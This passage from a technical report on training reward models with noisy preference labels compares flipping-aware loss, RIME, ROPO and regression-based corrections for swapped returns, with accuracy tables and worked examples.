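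After a warm-up that prepares the flip estimator, training alternates between the estimator and the chatbot. One theorem shows that the chatbot learns the right preferences if the flip probabilities are accurate, and another shows that the flip probabilities converge if the chatbot's preferences are accurate, but neither shows that the two converge when both start out wrong. The warm-up evidently matters, since accuracy at 20% flips on one dataset was between 77% and 85% without it and between 97% and 99% with it.

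These are the shares of clean test pairs that a 1-billion-parameter model ranked correctly:

| Method | UltraFeedback, no flips | 20% | 40% | HH_Golden, no flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.2% | 58.6% | 51.9% | 98.9% | 83.5% | 58.6% |
| Smoothed | 67.2% | 59.0% | 53.9% | 99.2% | 82.5% | 60.9% |
| Unbiased | 70.1% | 61.7% | 47.7% | 96.8% | 87.8% | 56.8% |
| ROPO | 70.8% | 58.9% | 54.1% | 98.8% | 82.9% | 62.0% |
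| Flipping-aware | 73.1% | 69.8% | 70.8% | 99.6% | 98.1% | 98.8% |

The noise barely affected the flipping-aware method, and models with 7 and 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern. But this noise was unusually easy for the method to undo. The researchers scored each pair with a logistic model of the same kind as the method's, then flipped every pair that scored above 0.8, so the errors completely filled one region of the data. A method that finds this region can flip all its labels back, which would explain why accuracy was no worse at 40% flips than at 20%. The researchers made the test harder by giving the estimator only the lengths, but it still used the same kind of formula that had generated the noise.

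With real annotators, a region where most labels look reversed could instead be one where people's preferences differ from what the model expects. Im and Grigas showed that the labels alone can't distinguish these cases. On UltraFeedback without added flips, the method raised accuracy by about five points, but the chatbot's win rate was 66.9%, compared with 67.0% for ordinary training.

### Filtering out surprising labels

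Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors. Partway through training, labels with a high loss are therefore more likely to be wrong than labels with a low one. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, use this to sort the labels for simulated robots into three groups at every update of the reward model:

- **Trust.** If the loss is below a lower threshold, the label stays.
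- **Drop.** If the loss is between the thresholds, the label has no effect on this update.
- **Reverse.** If the loss is above an upper threshold, training uses the opposite label.

The lower threshold comes from a short argument. If no clean label has a loss above m, the model gives every clean label a probability of at least $e^{-m}$. A wrong label then has a probability of at most $1-e^{-m}$, and a loss of at least

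$$-\log(1-e^{-m})\approx -\log m+\frac m2 .$$

With m = 0.2, the threshold is 1.71, so RIME accepts any label that the model gives a probability above 18%. In practice, RIME sets m to the largest loss among the labels it accepted at the previous update. It also adds an allowance that shrinks over time, so the filter is more lenient early on.

The argument fails for close comparisons. If the model gives a clean label a probability of one half, the label's loss is log 2, or about 0.69, and the threshold falls to about the same value. Without the extra allowance, RIME would then treat every label that contradicts the model's prediction as unreliable.

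If RIME accepts wrong labels, training on them also makes its model worse at recognising others. Cheng and colleagues reduce this risk by pretraining the reward model. Before any labels arrive, the robot explores, and the reward model learns to predict a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. With randomly flipped labels, RIME outperformed earlier methods on walking and manipulation tasks.

Liang and colleagues do something similar for chatbots with ROPO, which alternates between training on the current pairs and dropping a fixed share with the highest losses. It then generates new answers to make up for what the model might have learned from the dropped prompts. It doesn't reverse any labels. Its training loss, the mixture from the table of win rates, gives less weight than ordinary training does to labels that contradict a confident prediction. If the model gives a recorded preference a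 5% chance, the label has a weight of 0.95 in ordinary training but 0.40 in ROPO at the setting used for that table. Across three datasets, the win rate fell by at most 4% when 40% of the labels were flipped at random.

### When surprise is misleading

Both filters are poor at telling correct labels from wrong ones when a pair is close. Liang and colleagues give an example in which 60% of clean labels favour one answer and the flip rate is 30%. A model that fits the noisy labels perfectly gives that answer a 54% probability, so a correct label and a wrong one have nearly the same loss. If the model's prediction is more than four percentage points too low, the wrong label has the lower loss.

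Filters can also remove labels that reflect real disagreement. If 80% of careful judges prefer answer A, the other 20% of labels aren't errors, but a filter may drop them because the model gives them low probability. The preference for A then looks unanimous, so filtering tends to exaggerate reward gaps, whereas label flips shrink them.

Consistent errors are worse, because the model learns them. If annotators reverse 95% of the labels on one topic, a model that has fitted these labels gives each wrong label a loss of 0.05 and each correct one a loss of 3.0. The filter then keeps the errors and discards the correct labels, which RIME may even reverse. Li and colleagues found that RIME could do worse than methods without a filter when errors fell on pairs the reward model was unsure about.

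### Repairing swapped returns

Swapped returns need a different repair because they have no single opposite value to weigh against the recorded one. (For choices between two clips in random order, swapping at level q acts on each label like flipping at rate q/2, so the unbiased loss applies.)

If swap partners are random and q is known, the learner can undo the shrinkage towards the mean, whose factor λ is about 1 − q in a large dataset. Swapping doesn't change the mean $\bar y$, so the learner can calculate it from the observed labels and replace each label $\tilde y$ with

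$$\bar y+\frac{\tilde y-\bar y}{\lambda}.$$

With q = 0.3 and a mean of 20, the correction changes an observed return of 34 to 40. The corrected labels have the right averages, but individual labels are still wrong and are more spread out than before.

For reward models, the correction also removes the constant that favored long episodes. In the earlier two-route example, subtracting the 6 extra points from every label before training gives learned returns of 21 for the quick route and 17.5 for the slow one, so the quick route correctly ranks higher.

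A wrong guess about q does limited harm. If the learner assumes 0.2 instead of 0.3, the corrected gaps are 87.5% of their true size, and 2.5 of the 6 extra points remain. The assumption about partners is riskier. If half the labels are swapped with labels of almost the same value, the gaps hardly shrink, and the correction nearly doubles them. In the general case, the learner needs the probability of every possible mismatch. Slawski and Ben-David call this requirement the main shortcoming of earlier corrections, which can also have large errors even when they reduce the bias.

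Their own method doesn't need these probabilities. It treats mismatched labels as outliers in a linear regression:

$$y_i = x_i^{\top}\beta + f_i + \text{noise}.$$

Here $x_i$ holds the features of item i, β holds the slopes, and $f_i$ is an extra error that is zero unless the label belongs to another item. The fit allows only a few large values of $f_i$, so a label far from the trend has little influence on the slopes.

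The method works if mismatches are rare. With k mismatches among n items, the error bound depends on k log(n/k)/n, which must be small. For 10,000 items, this quantity is 0.05 when 1% of labels are mismatched and 0.36 when 30% are, a rate close to the swap levels that Early and colleagues tested. The number of mismatches must be limited because a learner that may reorder all the labels can find a slope in pure noise by pairing high labels with high feature values. The theory also assumes normally distributed features.

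Once the slopes are known, the learner can try to match labels to items again by sorting both the predicted and the observed returns and pairing them by rank. Suppose B's return of 10 and E's return of 50 were swapped in the six-trajectory example, and the regression predicts 12 for B and 47 for E. Sorting then correctly assigns 10 to B and 50 to E.

### Why the pairing is harder to recover than the slope

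Every item contributes to the estimate of a slope, so errors average out as the dataset grows. Recovering the full pairing gets harder with more data, because every item must be matched correctly and there are more near-ties. If 1,000 predicted returns are scattered at random between 0 and 100, the two closest are typically about 0.0001 apart; with 10,000, the gap is about 0.000001. Any noise larger than the gap can put them in the wrong order. Slawski and Ben-David show that recovering the full pairing, even when the true slopes are known, requires a far higher signal-to-noise ratio than estimating the slopes does.

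The pairs that are hardest to match matter least. If two trajectories have returns of 40.0 and 40.1 and the learner gets them the wrong way round, the error has almost no effect on the slope or on a reward model.

Sorting can also create errors by moving correct labels. Ota and Imaizumi discourage this by adding a fixed penalty for every label that moves. Their algorithm finds the best reassignment under this penalty in time proportional to n³, and it recovers the true pairing with high probability if the mismatched items have sufficiently distinct predictions. They also provide a test for whether a dataset contains any mismatches. When the pairing remains uncertain, they simulate the noise many times, collect the pairings that fit best, and combine the confidence regions for the slopes from all of those pairings.

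### Methods and noise models compared

In this table, "assumed" means the method's theory or design relies on the noise model. "Tested" and "untested" refer to the studies described in this report, and a dash means the method doesn't apply.

| Method | Random flips | Unequal flip rates | Item-dependent flips | Chosen flips | Swapped returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased loss | Assumed, tested | Untested | Tested, mixed results | Tested, harmful | – |
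| Label smoothing | Assumed, tested, mixed results | Untested | Tested, mixed results | Untested | – |
| Matrix correction | Assumed (equal rates) | Assumed, tested on images and text | Untested | Untested | – |
| Symmetric loss | Assumed, tested | Assumed, untested | Untested | Untested | – |
| Flipping-aware loss | Assumed (constant probability), untested | Untested | Assumed, tested on simulated flips | Untested | – |
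| RIME | Assumed, tested | Untested | Tested, mixed results | Tested, mixed results | – |
| ROPO | Assumed, tested | Assumed, untested | Tested, mixed results | Untested | – |
| Undoing the shrinkage | – | – | – | – | Assumed, untested |
| Robust regression and re-matching | – | – | – | – | Assumed if swaps are rare, untested on reward models |
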